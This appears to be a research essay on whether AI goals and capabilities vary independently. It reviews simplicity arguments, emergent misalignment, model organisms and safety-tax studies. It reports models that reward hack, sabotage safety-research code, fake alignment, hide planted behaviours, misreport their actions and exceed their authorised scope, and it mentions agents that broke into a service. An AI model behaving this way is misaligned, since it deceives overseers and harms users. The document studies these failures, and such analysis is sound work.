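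Another participant was unconvinced, because if simplicity determines the weights, it isn't clear why the counting is needed. If a biased coin comes up heads in 600 of 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its probability of heads is wrong, yet we can be confident that the probability is close to 0.6. The participant also noted that assistants trained to follow instructions mostly in English will follow them in other languages too. If unintended generalisations always outweighed intended ones, these assistants wouldn't work.

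Carlsmith considered the simplicity argument for schemers and thought the effect was probably small. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of its capacity to represent 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most a millionth of its capacity, so a simpler goal wouldn't save much. Any capable model will also need these concepts anyway, to understand the people it works with. A simpler goal could therefore save only on the capacity needed to make the model's motives refer to a concept it already has. He thought the strongest remaining form of the argument was that some concepts must be easier to refer to in this way than others, and that among so many schemer-like goals there is probably an easy one.

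Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. An overfitting network could give the same answer to everything outside its training set, which seems simpler than generalising, but networks don't do this. This parody is weaker than the first, because a network that gives a constant answer to new examples still has to store every training example, and that list gets longer as the training set grows. A schemer needs only a goal and the general ability to work out what its trainers want, and a capable model may already have that ability.

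### Simplicity bias in small networks

Experiments on small networks support the idea that simple functions have an advantage. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, considered what happens if someone sets a network's weights at random without training it. Let $P(f)$ be the probability that the network then computes the function $f$. They argued that

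$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

where $\tilde{K}(f)$ is an estimate of how long a description $f$ needs, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. If $a$ is 1, every extra bit of description halves the highest probability that a function can have. The bound requires that the rule leading from weights to functions is itself simple, and that many settings of the weights produce the same function. It is only a ceiling. It doesn't prove that a network is biased, but it does mean that any function with a high probability must be simple.

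To test this, they used a network that takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives one output, also 0 or 1. There are $2^7 = 128$ possible combinations of inputs, so we can write any function as a list of 128 outputs, and there are $2^{128}$ such lists, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. A list of 128 zeros is simple because a short rule generates it, while most lists look random and can't be compressed. The researchers set the weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. All the functions that appeared often were simple. They estimated by extrapolation that the probabilities of the most and least likely functions differ by about 39 orders of magnitude.

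In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the networks' bias towards simple functions to test whether it, rather than some other property, makes them generalise well. In networks with a certain kind of unit, drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakens this bias. They trained such networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them uniformly at random does no better than guessing on the other half. When the target function was simple, the strongly biased network made few mistakes and the weakly biased one made many more. Both did badly when the target was very complicated. The same pattern appeared in larger networks that learned to classify small pictures.

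The required strength of the bias is surprisingly precise. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If the probability of each falls as $2^{-K}$, a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complicated one. If the probability falls only as $2^{-0.9K}$, the total grows as $2^{0.1K}$, so functions with complexity 120 are together about a thousand times as likely as those with complexity 20. In the weakly biased network, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complicated ones that it usually ended up with one. Networks generalise because their bias is strong enough to offset the greater number of complicated functions.

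Developers train networks by gradient descent rather than by picking weights at random. In 2021, Mingard and other researchers compared the two methods across many data sets and architectures. They found that gradient descent arrives at each function about as often as random sampling does, counting only the random weights that fit the training data. But Mingard and colleagues think further biases from the optimiser probably contributed a lot to the progress of systems like GPT-4.

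### Simple for which learner?

The length of a description depends on the language. If a programming language had a one-letter command for making paperclips, the goal of making paperclips would be very short in it. Theorists often set this aside because a program in one language can run in any other with a translator added, which takes only a fixed number of bits. Those bits hardly matter for very long programs. But the result in the example with 1,001 goals depended on the difference between 20 and 35 bits, and a translator could easily be longer than 15 bits.

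*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives conditions under which a system with a slightly wrong goal could cause a catastrophe, but it does not say how probable a catastrophe is. A preference for simplicity would be a natural way to estimate how likely the wrong goal is. The paper gives no probability because one can make any given goal as likely or unlikely as one likes by choosing a suitable language to describe goals in. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) raises a related doubt about the experiments. It argues that the preferences of networks with randomly set parameters are of little use as a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity, because they are the restrictive assumptions of a particular kind of learner.

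Both points count against arguments that predict an AI's goals from how simple those goals are in the abstract, whether the predicted goal is making paperclips or being helpful. Simplicity can still be a useful idea, because an actual network trained by a particular method learns some things more easily than others, and researchers can measure which.

*Patterning* (2026) describes theoretical work on reinforcement learning in which a learner may settle on a simple policy even when a more complicated one earns more reward. An agent trained on CoinRun could then keep running right even if doing so misses the coin in a few training levels. The paper proposes choosing training data that make the unwanted solution more complicated, so that the learner's bias towards simplicity works against it.

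Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, makes a different argument against counting. Developers start from existing systems and human data, so the size of the space of possible minds is little help in predicting where they will end up. Gyges compares this to evolution, which modifies proteins that already work. The ones that let us see red and green, for example, are about 96% alike. Creationists sometimes calculate the minuscule chance that a working protein would assemble itself from scratch, but that isn't how proteins evolve. This is a good reason to stop imagining random draws, but it isn't reassuring about goals. Experiments on language models show that small steps from a well-behaved system don't always lead to other well-behaved systems.

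### What large models find simple

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with programs that contain security holes, without telling the user. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. These included claims that AIs should enslave humans and advice that could get somebody hurt. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment because nothing in the fine-tuning examples mentioned enslaving anyone.

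The training data fitted at least two tendencies, one to write insecure code and one to be harmful in general. In a similar case, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that training favoured the general tendency, though the narrow one might seem simpler to describe because it covers less. For *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, they trained models on bad medical advice and tried to make them harmful only in medicine. Ordinary fine-tuning tended to make them harmful everywhere. To get the narrow habit, the researchers had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and went on training, the narrow model became generally harmful. The general solution fitted the training examples better for the same amount of change to the model, and random disturbances damaged it less.

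This makes sense if the model already has a concept of a harmful adviser. Training then only has to strengthen that concept, while the narrow habit also requires limiting the harmful advice to medicine. Carlsmith's point about existing concepts therefore seems to apply to harm as much as to honesty.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found something like this concept inside a model (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They identified a pattern of activations that was strong in misaligned models and also responded to morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening the pattern made a model's answers more harmful, and weakening it made them less so. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples made a misaligned model behave well again.

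Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), at Anthropic, develop this into a more general account in *The Persona Selection Model*. They suggest that a language model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, and that later training mostly selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about what the assistant is like. Someone who secretly puts security holes in a customer's program is probably malicious in other ways, so a model that learns to do this also becomes more likely to do other malicious things.

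The account explains why the broad habit is easier to learn. It also implies that the harm shouldn't spread if the same code appears in a setting where an honest person would write it. Betley and colleagues had already tested this by keeping the insecure programs but changing the requests, so that users asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. The resulting model showed no such general misalignment.

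This is better evidence about models' goals than any count of possible goals. It partly supports Pope's view that human data shape what models become, although human text includes many villains. It may apply less to systems that developers train mainly by reinforcement learning, whose behaviour could become unlike that of any character in human text.

### The same cheating under a different description

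If training examples work as evidence about a character, developers can change what a model learns by changing what the examples seem to show. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan et al., 2025) illustrates this with training answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers would normally pick up both habits. If the training prompt says that the assistant always speaks Spanish, the model still learns to write in capitals, but it answers in English without that instruction. This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to make it a general habit.

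Anthropic used the same idea in a more realistic setting in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program stop early and report that all its tests had passed. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, chosen because this kind of cheating worked on them. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, including a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. In about half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, its private reasoning showed that it was pretending to be aligned.

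In a repeat of the training, the prompt said that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated at a rate above 99%, but its misalignment on the other tests was 75% to 90% lower. The tasks, the scoring and the skill the model acquired were the same as before, but cheating no longer meant breaking the rules.

Ordinary safety training worked less well. After the researchers trained the cheating model to give answers people prefer in conversation, it behaved well in similar conversations but remained misaligned in some tasks where it had to act on its own. A developer who tested it only in conversation might have thought the problem was gone.

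These results support implementation dependence, the claim that feasible methods can produce either aligned or misaligned AI. The two methods differed by a few words in a prompt, so both were plainly feasible, and they produced clearly different dispositions in models that were about equally good at the rewarded behaviour. If pragmatic inevitability were true, and almost all feasible methods led to one goal, a change this small should have made little difference.

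These results don't show that developers can choose a goal freely, as value loadability would require. The prompt reduced misalignment but didn't eliminate it, and it worked by moving the model between dispositions that pretraining had already made easy to learn. The researchers also knew which behaviour they were inoculating against, whereas developers who haven't noticed that their tasks reward cheating wouldn't know to write the prompt.

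## Whether goals and capabilities vary together in existing systems

Anthropic's two cheating models were about equally good at cheating but behaved very differently elsewhere. If goals and capabilities are mostly independent in practice, such cases should be common. Researchers should be able to change a model's goals without making it much less capable, and models that become more capable should not all develop the same goals. The first prediction is easier to test, because retraining a finished model costs far less than building a more capable one.

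### Giving a model a new goal

Safety researchers sometimes train models to have hidden or harmful dispositions to test ways of finding them. They call the results model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. In 2025, Marks and other researchers made a well-known one that pursued a hidden objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56. They trained each copy of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and then to avoid admitting it. Every copy showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

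Developers can train one capable model to behave in many different ways. It is less clear what else this training changes, because few such projects measured it. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) lists 11 earlier projects, only four of which reported a test of general knowledge. For the model that Marks and others made, it lists only a measurement of how often the model showed the target behaviour.

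In the studies that checked, models mostly kept their knowledge. The usual test is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. According to Wang and colleagues, models that another team trained to be deceptive in 2024 had scores that changed by 1 to 6% on MMLU and two other tests, and some scores rose. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three open models to take on 11 characters, including a humorous, a deeply caring and a malevolent one, with little or no effect on common benchmarks.

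*Bioalignment* (2026) tested a more unusual disposition, a preference for biological systems. Across two models and five tests, the largest drop in score was 2.4 points, for a Llama model on easy science questions. A Qwen model gained 1.3 points on the same questions. But Qwen's disposition changed little, from −0.111 to −0.057 on the paper's own scale, and a small change of goal could leave capabilities mostly intact even if a large one would reduce them.

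The most informative comparison is in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), which trained some models on the words of a malicious character and others on advice that was simply incorrect. The incorrect advice lowered MMLU scores across subjects, while the malicious character left them almost unchanged. We would expect this from Yudkowsky's distinction between wanting paperclips and believing that 2 + 2 = 5. A malicious adviser needs to know the right answer as much as a good one does, so training a model to be malicious shouldn't make it lose knowledge.

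### Skills that a knowledge exam misses

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, so a model can do well on it even if it can no longer hold a conversation. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) trained versions of Qwen3.6-27B on claims about Brexit or Germany's cannabis law. Versions trained on wrong claims became misaligned, but their MMLU scores stayed within about a point of the original's. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, they scored five to eight points lower than versions trained on true claims. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a June 2026 post by Tan and others, found the same pattern in a range of altered models, some of which kept their exam scores but became considerably worse at following instructions.

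The training method seems to cause much of this damage. Wang and colleagues compared two models that each showed the same planted behaviour in 71% of cases, and found that one answered ordinary messages normally while the other repeated itself. They also examined 80 small models that another team had trained to follow a hidden decision rule by imitating target answers. These models' conversation scores averaged 85.7% of the original model's. Wang and colleagues then trained new versions by showing the model pairs of answers and rewarding it for favouring one over the other. These versions followed the same rules and recovered much of the lost quality.

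In another experiment, they trained a general-purpose chat model to have medical biases, such as recommending aggressive treatment to young patients whatever their condition. They then averaged the biased model's weights with the original's:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{biased}}$$

For one model with the age bias, the bias was about as strong at $q = 0.8$ as at $q = 1$, and it fell below the researchers' threshold only at $q = 0.6$ or less. As the researchers mixed in more of the original model, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original's. If the same disposition can come with either serious damage or very little, it can't require most of that damage. But a bias on one kind of question is closer to a habit than a goal, and nobody has shown that a long-term goal could be added with as little damage.

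Instruction following is also an awkward measure of capability. A model that ignores a word limit may have lost the ability to count words, or its goals may have changed so that it gives less weight to the user's request. IFEval can't distinguish between the two. A loss of capability can also be mistaken for a change in goals, since, as *Knowingly Wrong* points out, a damaged model can look misaligned on almost any test.

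### What it costs to make a model safer

Safety training changes a model's goals too, or is meant to. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability the safety tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. If $\theta_0$ stands for the model's weights before safety training, $\theta$ for its weights afterwards and $\mathcal{J}_r$ for its reasoning performance, then the change is

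$$\Delta_r = \mathcal{J}_r(\theta) - \mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0)$$

and there is a tax whenever this is negative.

Safety training can greatly reduce a model's reasoning accuracy. *Safety Tax* (2025) trained two reasoning models on examples of direct refusal, and their accuracy fell by 15.16 and 14.64 points. A second set of safety examples, which the researchers thought might be closer to the models' own way of reasoning, also reduced accuracy, and it left one model less safe than training on refusals did.

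Malice did not lower scores on MMLU, while refusal lowered scores by 15 points on a harder test, but this difference doesn't show that good goals reduce capability more than bad ones. Picking one letter on MMLU is much less demanding than a long chain of reasoning, and a malicious model might have lost just as much on the harder test. *Safety Tax* also found that the earlier training in reasoning had made the models less safe. If reasoning training damages safety and safety training damages reasoning, each stage probably overwrites part of what the model learned before. In that case, safety and reasoning would trade off even if being safe were fully compatible with reasoning well.

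Some attempts to reduce the tax fit this explanation. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that, during safety training, freezes the weights most important for reasoning. It also reports that, in another study, safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a much broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to fix ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and power seeking. The agents trained small open models, with about 30 minutes on one chip for each attempt. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude found fixes for all ten "without degrading capabilities".

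Chen and colleagues did measure capability, and their results were mixed. MMLU scores were flat or higher for eight of the ten fixes. Scores on school mathematics problems fell by 10 points with the fix for reward hacking and by 5 with the fix for social bias. IFEval scores fell with all ten fixes, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them.

The study counted these fixes as preserving capability because it rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original's. With 200 test prompts, each score is uncertain by about six points in either direction, so the intervals overlap until the drop reaches roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. If training had no effect on instruction following and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, ten independent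 scores would all fall about once in 1,024 tries. These ten scores aren't independent, because several of the models were trained from the same original and all were tested on the same prompts, but some real loss seems likely.

The loss may not be necessary, though. The agents were trying to get the highest safety score while still passing the check, so they gained nothing by losing two points instead of ten. A search that rewarded them for preserving skills might have found fixes that reduced those skills less.

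### How much a small handicap matters

Suppose a developer who insists on a particular goal ends up with a system that is 5% less productive. Christiano's model of a race between two projects, in which the more productive one wins, illustrates the possible effect. Each project's productivity is log-normally distributed with a standard deviation of a factor of 2, so about two thirds of projects would fall between half and twice the median.

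If $h$ is the handicap and $s$ is the factor by which productivity varies, the handicapped project wins with probability

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(1-h)}{\sqrt{2}\,\ln s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both projects vary. For a 5% handicap and a factor of 2, the fraction is $-0.051/0.980$, or about $-0.052$, which gives 47.9%, in line with Christiano's estimate.

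Luck hides the handicap here, so the answer changes if there is less luck:

| Handicap | Productivity varies by a factor of 2 | By a factor of 1.5 | By a factor of 1.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 47.9% | 46.4% | 35.2% |
| 15% | 43.4% | 38.8% | 11.4% |
| 50% | 24.0% | 11.3% | 0.00001% |

According to Arbital, Christiano says a long race can have the same effect because good and bad luck may average out. If each project's luck changed 100 times and the project with the higher average log productivity won, a project with a 5% handicap would win only about 30% of the time, even with a factor of 2.

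A handicap also reduces a project's chance of winning by a larger proportion when it has more rivals. One of ten equal projects has a 10% chance of winning. A 5% handicap lowers that to about 8.9%, so the project loses about 11% of its chance, compared with 4% when it has a single rival. The winner of a large race has usually had exceptionally good luck, and a handicapped project needs even better luck to win.

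Christiano called a 5% disadvantage "regrettable but certainly not catastrophic". Taking his other views into account, he put the overall loss at perhaps tenths of a percent, and hoped that even a little coordination between developers would avoid it. He worried more that sloppy estimates would lead people to think one approach to AI was 10% as effective as another when it was really 0.0001% as effective.

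A five-point drop in a benchmark score can mean a much larger loss of productivity, or none. Suppose a model completes each step of a task with 90% reliability and safety training lowers this to 85%. On a task with 20 steps, its chance of getting everything right falls from about 12% to about 4%, so it loses two thirds of its successes. If the lost points were all on questions that nobody needs it to answer, it would lose no productivity. Changing a model's goal lowers its scores only slightly on most tests, but we can't tell from those scores which column or row of the table applies.

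### Whether more capable models have more coherent preferences

Another way to study the relationship is to compare models that differ in capability and see whether their goals differ too. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) did this with preferences in *Utility Engineering*. They gave models many choices between outcomes and tested whether a single utility scale could account for each model's answers. No such scale can fit circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles. As models became more capable, their choices fitted a single scale better, and different models' scales became more alike.

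*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* supports the trend in coherence. It measures how decisive a model's preferences are and finds that, among ordinary models, decisiveness rises with capability. Taylor's argument about limited computing power predicts roughly the same trend. Both the trend and the argument concern the form of a goal more than its content.

The same post found that nearly all the altered models it tested were less decisive than the models they came from. This held at every model size tested, though weaker models had less decisiveness to lose. A model can therefore keep its knowledge and still lose some of the coherence that usually comes with it. The training may have damaged the model in a way that MMLU does not detect, or it may have added a new disposition without removing the old one, so that the model's answers sometimes reflect one and sometimes the other. In both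 cases, a developer who retrains a coherent model towards another goal may get a less coherent one, at least with the methods researchers have used to make model organisms. This is a better reason to doubt that goals can easily be changed independently of capabilities than the small losses on knowledge exams.

Answers to such questions may not be preferences at all. Someone who has to choose between two outcomes must name one even if they have no view. A model's choice could depend on the wording of the question or the order of the outcomes, and it might disappear if "no preference" were an allowed answer. Asking each question in several ways would remove some of this instability, but consistent answers would still show only how a model answers questions. A rat shows that it has a goal by finding a new route to the water, whereas a model that consistently ranks one outcome above another might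 do nothing to bring it about when given a computer and a task.

Anthropic warns that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated, and the company saw signs of such recognition in some of its simulated deployments. More capable models are presumably better at recognising tests, so a trend in measured behaviour could come partly from that improvement.

### Noise, shared data and shared training

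Even if models' preferences become more alike as capability increases, that wouldn't show that capability leads to particular goals, because several other things change at the same time.

One of them is noise. If two models have similar preferences but answer erratically, their measured preferences will look different. The standard correction for this is

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$$

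where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities of the two sets of measurements, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the true correlation is 0.8 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the measured correlation is 0.4. If the reliabilities rise to 0.95, it is 0.76, although the preferences are no closer than before. Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence rises with capability, so part of the apparent convergence could come from clearer measurements.

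Language models may also converge because, as Pope emphasises, they learn from much the same web pages. Larger models absorb those pages more thoroughly, so they may agree more with one another, including on the pages' errors. Developers also give their strongest models a lot of further training, often with similar aims such as helpfulness and honesty. Convergence of this kind would be real, but it would depend on choices that developers could make differently.

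The experiments on changed goals help to separate these explanations. Maiya and colleagues made caring and malevolent versions of the same models with about the same benchmark scores. *Character as a Latent Variable* reports a similar result for malicious models, using MMLU. Disposition changed a great deal while capability stayed nearly constant, so capability at this level can't determine disposition. Capability may still make some dispositions easier to reach or keep, or the range of possible dispositions may be narrower in much more capable systems.

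A direct test would be to train small and large models on several collections of text that express different values. Capability would be the better explanation if the large models resembled one another regardless of collection, and shared data would be the better explanation if each large model matched its own collection more closely than the small one did. This would be expensive because large models would have to be trained from scratch on each collection. The comparison of vision and language models was a less expensive version of this test for representations, and its results pointed towards shared data.

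### Similar models with different failings

Chen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that equally capable models from different laboratories have different failings, which would be unexpected if capability largely determined a system's goals. For each alignment failure, they chose a small open model with a lot of room for improvement, after excluding models that scored too near the top or bottom of the tests. They chose Google's Gemma for deception; Meta's Llama for power seeking and hallucination; Alibaba's Qwen for sycophancy, reward hacking and obeying instructions hidden in documents; Microsoft's Phi for privacy violations and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests); and the Allen Institute's Olmo for social bias and false confidence.

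The models had between about two and seven billion parameters, so they were similar in size but not exactly matched in ability. They were chosen as a practical step in the study, not to rank the laboratories. Still, no single model was the worst at everything, though we might expect one to be if general ability were what mattered.

Chen and colleagues also tried a frontier model, though only within one company. They had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The researchers rejected data that made the model refuse more harmless requests. After about 60 hours, the best data set, with some 2,400 examples, brought that version to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version. A frontier model's measured behaviour can therefore depend a lot on a small amount of late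 training, but an audit score can't establish that the model's goals would persist through long autonomous tasks.

### A newer model that behaved worse

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests, the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform without checking with the user. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the reports didn't name.

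The model had meanwhile become better at complex tasks. This is enough to show that more capable models don't automatically behave better, but one model isn't enough to show that behavior gets worse as capability grows. OpenAI had not yet found the cause, and nobody outside the company could check how large the differences were.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports an improvement that might explain how the two changes are connected. The new model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before it had finished a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope and still let it push through obstacles. An agent that finds a file locked can give up, ask for permission or look for another way in. If its training rewards finished work, looking for another way in will often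 score best. This persistence will also raise the agent's scores on capability tests, even though other tests count it as misbehaviour.

If this is what happened, goals and capabilities varied together because of what the training rewarded. OpenAI's o3 may be an earlier example, since the reinforcement learning that trained it to solve problems also made it side more with the grader. An agent could in principle both push through ordinary obstacles and stop at the ones that mark a limit on its authority, but its training would have to distinguish the two.

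OpenAI apparently thinks it can provide this. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. If a later version keeps the new skills and stays within its limits, that will be good evidence that goals and capabilities can vary independently. If it becomes safer only by giving up more easily, the two will look harder to separate.

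The decision to shelve the model also affects what outsiders can learn from released models. Suppose developers build ten moderately capable models and ten highly capable ones, and half of each group misbehave. They release all the moderate ones but hold back the highly capable ones that misbehave, since those could do more harm. Among the 20 models they built, capability and good behaviour are unrelated. Among the 15 they release, five of the ten moderate models behave well, and so do all five highly capable ones. Someone who studied only the released models would find a strong correlation and might conclude that capability improves behaviour, when the correlation arose because the developers tested the models and held some back.

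## How many kinds of capable system developers can reach

Nearly all the most capable general-purpose AI systems that developers have built are language models with further training. This may be because few other designs would work, in which case the goals that language models tend to acquire are a good guide to the goals of capable AI in general. Or other designs might work but have never had the same money, data and hardware, in which case later systems could have quite different goals.

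### What keeps the set small

The most obvious limit is cost. Training a leading system is so expensive that developers test ideas on small models and drop the ideas that do badly. A method that works only at large scale may never get a proper trial.

Data is another limit. Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that can still improve a strong system. A system can sometimes get around this by generating its own data. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then produced a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. This worked because a program can check whether a formal proof is valid, which no program can do for a legal strategy or an apology.

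Existing hardware favours designs that run well on it. David Silver's startup, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to avoid dependence on human data, but Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that it will use Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Richard Sutton's company, Oak Lab, has a more radical aim. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, it hopes to build a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, which is about what a human brain uses and far less than a model of that size needs on today's chips.

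Competition can eliminate goals as well as methods. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discusses this in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. A careful company might try to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI about as versatile as people) with no preferences about the future state of the world, because such preferences give a system reasons to gain power. Byrnes expects this AGI would achieve little and lose to one from a less cautious company. If so, the surviving systems would tend to be both capable and inclined to seek power, even though developers could have built systems without those preferences.

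### What became of the methods that failed

In 2023, Pope listed eleven approaches that researchers had tried in order to improve performance, and wrote that they mostly didn't work very well. Several were meant to improve the learning process itself, for example by letting networks edit their own weights, training networks to optimise other networks, or using simulated evolution to find better architectures. Others used learning rules from biology or more elaborate corrections to gradient descent. In the last few, language models rewrote their own training data or set themselves programming exercises.

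One of the eleven was already a success. Pope identified it as Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model helps produce its own training data, and called it arguably the state of the art in aligning language models.

Practice without human examples has since worked much better than one would expect from the list. Silver and Sutton report that models have increasingly learned to use code and software tools by running programs and observing the results. People often still choose the exercises, so this differs slightly from what Pope described. Automated searches for architectures and learning algorithms have also produced improvements. These results are no reason to think better of other approaches, such as learning rules borrowed from biology.

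The successes have mostly added to the usual approach without replacing it, as Pope expected. He argued that advances in capability typically work with existing methods, so developers could, for instance, apply the usual training on human preferences to an architecture found by evolutionary search. This pattern is good evidence for his view that few learning processes work. It is less reassuring about goals, because a method can be easy to add and still change what a system aims at. Reinforcement learning, for example, was easy to add to language models, and OpenAI's o3 sided more with its grader as that training went on.

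An approach's failure by 2023 is also limited evidence that it will keep failing. Neural networks themselves disappointed people for decades, until computers became fast enough and data plentiful enough.

### Independence as an engineering question

People who discuss the orthogonality thesis usually assume that an AGI exists and ask what goals it might have. In a 2026 post, *The orthogonality question is an engineering question*, Nate Showell suggests starting from a particular goal and asking whether anyone could realistically build a general intelligence that has it. The answer depends on which designs developers can reach, and experience can help to answer that.

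Showell thinks experience so far suggests that training on narrow goals doesn't produce general capability. Protein-folding models only fold proteins, and chess engines only play chess. Predicting text has led to broader abilities than most other objectives, but he says that language models are still poor at understanding images and acting in physical environments, and uneven even at language tasks. He treats each such failure as evidence, though usually weak, that narrow training signals can't teach a system enough to make it general. Enormous computing power might change this, but the result would no longer be practical.

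The chess engine's environment is as narrow as its objective, so the example can't show which of them limits what the engine learns. It sees only chess positions, so it couldn't learn about weather or money whatever its objective. Silver and Sutton take nearly the opposite view from Showell. They cite an argument that one reward could be enough to produce broad intelligence, because achieving even a simple goal in a complicated environment may require many skills. A machine that had to make a profit from a real shop would benefit from learning about prices, customers, employment law and the weather. To find out whether narrow objectives limit capabilities, researchers would have to keep the objective fixed and make the environment richer.

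Language models come fairly close to this test. Predicting the next token is a very narrow objective, arguably as narrow as winning at chess, but the text they train on covers almost every subject. This training produced systems with broad abilities, which suggests that a narrow objective does not prevent breadth if the data are varied enough.

The history of reinforcement learning gives Showell some support, though. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the method mastered Go, poker and StarCraft II but did not progress from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems. Nobody has yet trained a general system from scratch on a single reward in the real world.

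Even if Showell is right about training objectives, a general system might still have a narrow goal. Developers could first train a system on varied data to make it general, then train it towards something narrow. His argument would then restrict the order of training more than the final combination of capabilities and goals. Experiments on altered models suggest that later training can change dispositions with little loss of knowledge, but those dispositions were mostly closer to habits than to a lasting goal like making paperclips.

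His claims about what language models can't do are partly out of date. Pope pointed out in 2023 that the transformer, the architecture behind language models, also learns to recognise images, process audio and play games with almost no modification. By 2025, according to Silver and Sutton, prototype agents were operating computers through the same interface people use. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were acting in an environment, though a digital one.

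AI capabilities are still somewhat uneven. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) mentions that even sophisticated models can struggle to describe a hand's movements in videos of stroke patients. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says that a person can learn to drive in about a week with minimal instruction, while self-driving cars took dozens of experts, 15 years and five billion dollars. One commenter replied that a learner driver already has more than a dozen years of experience of the world, and that people have spent a century redesigning roads to suit human drivers.

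### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton think a system that imitates people can't go far beyond what people know. An AI trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the actions of spirits, and more imitation would not have corrected that explanation. They want agents that act in the world over long periods and learn from the consequences.

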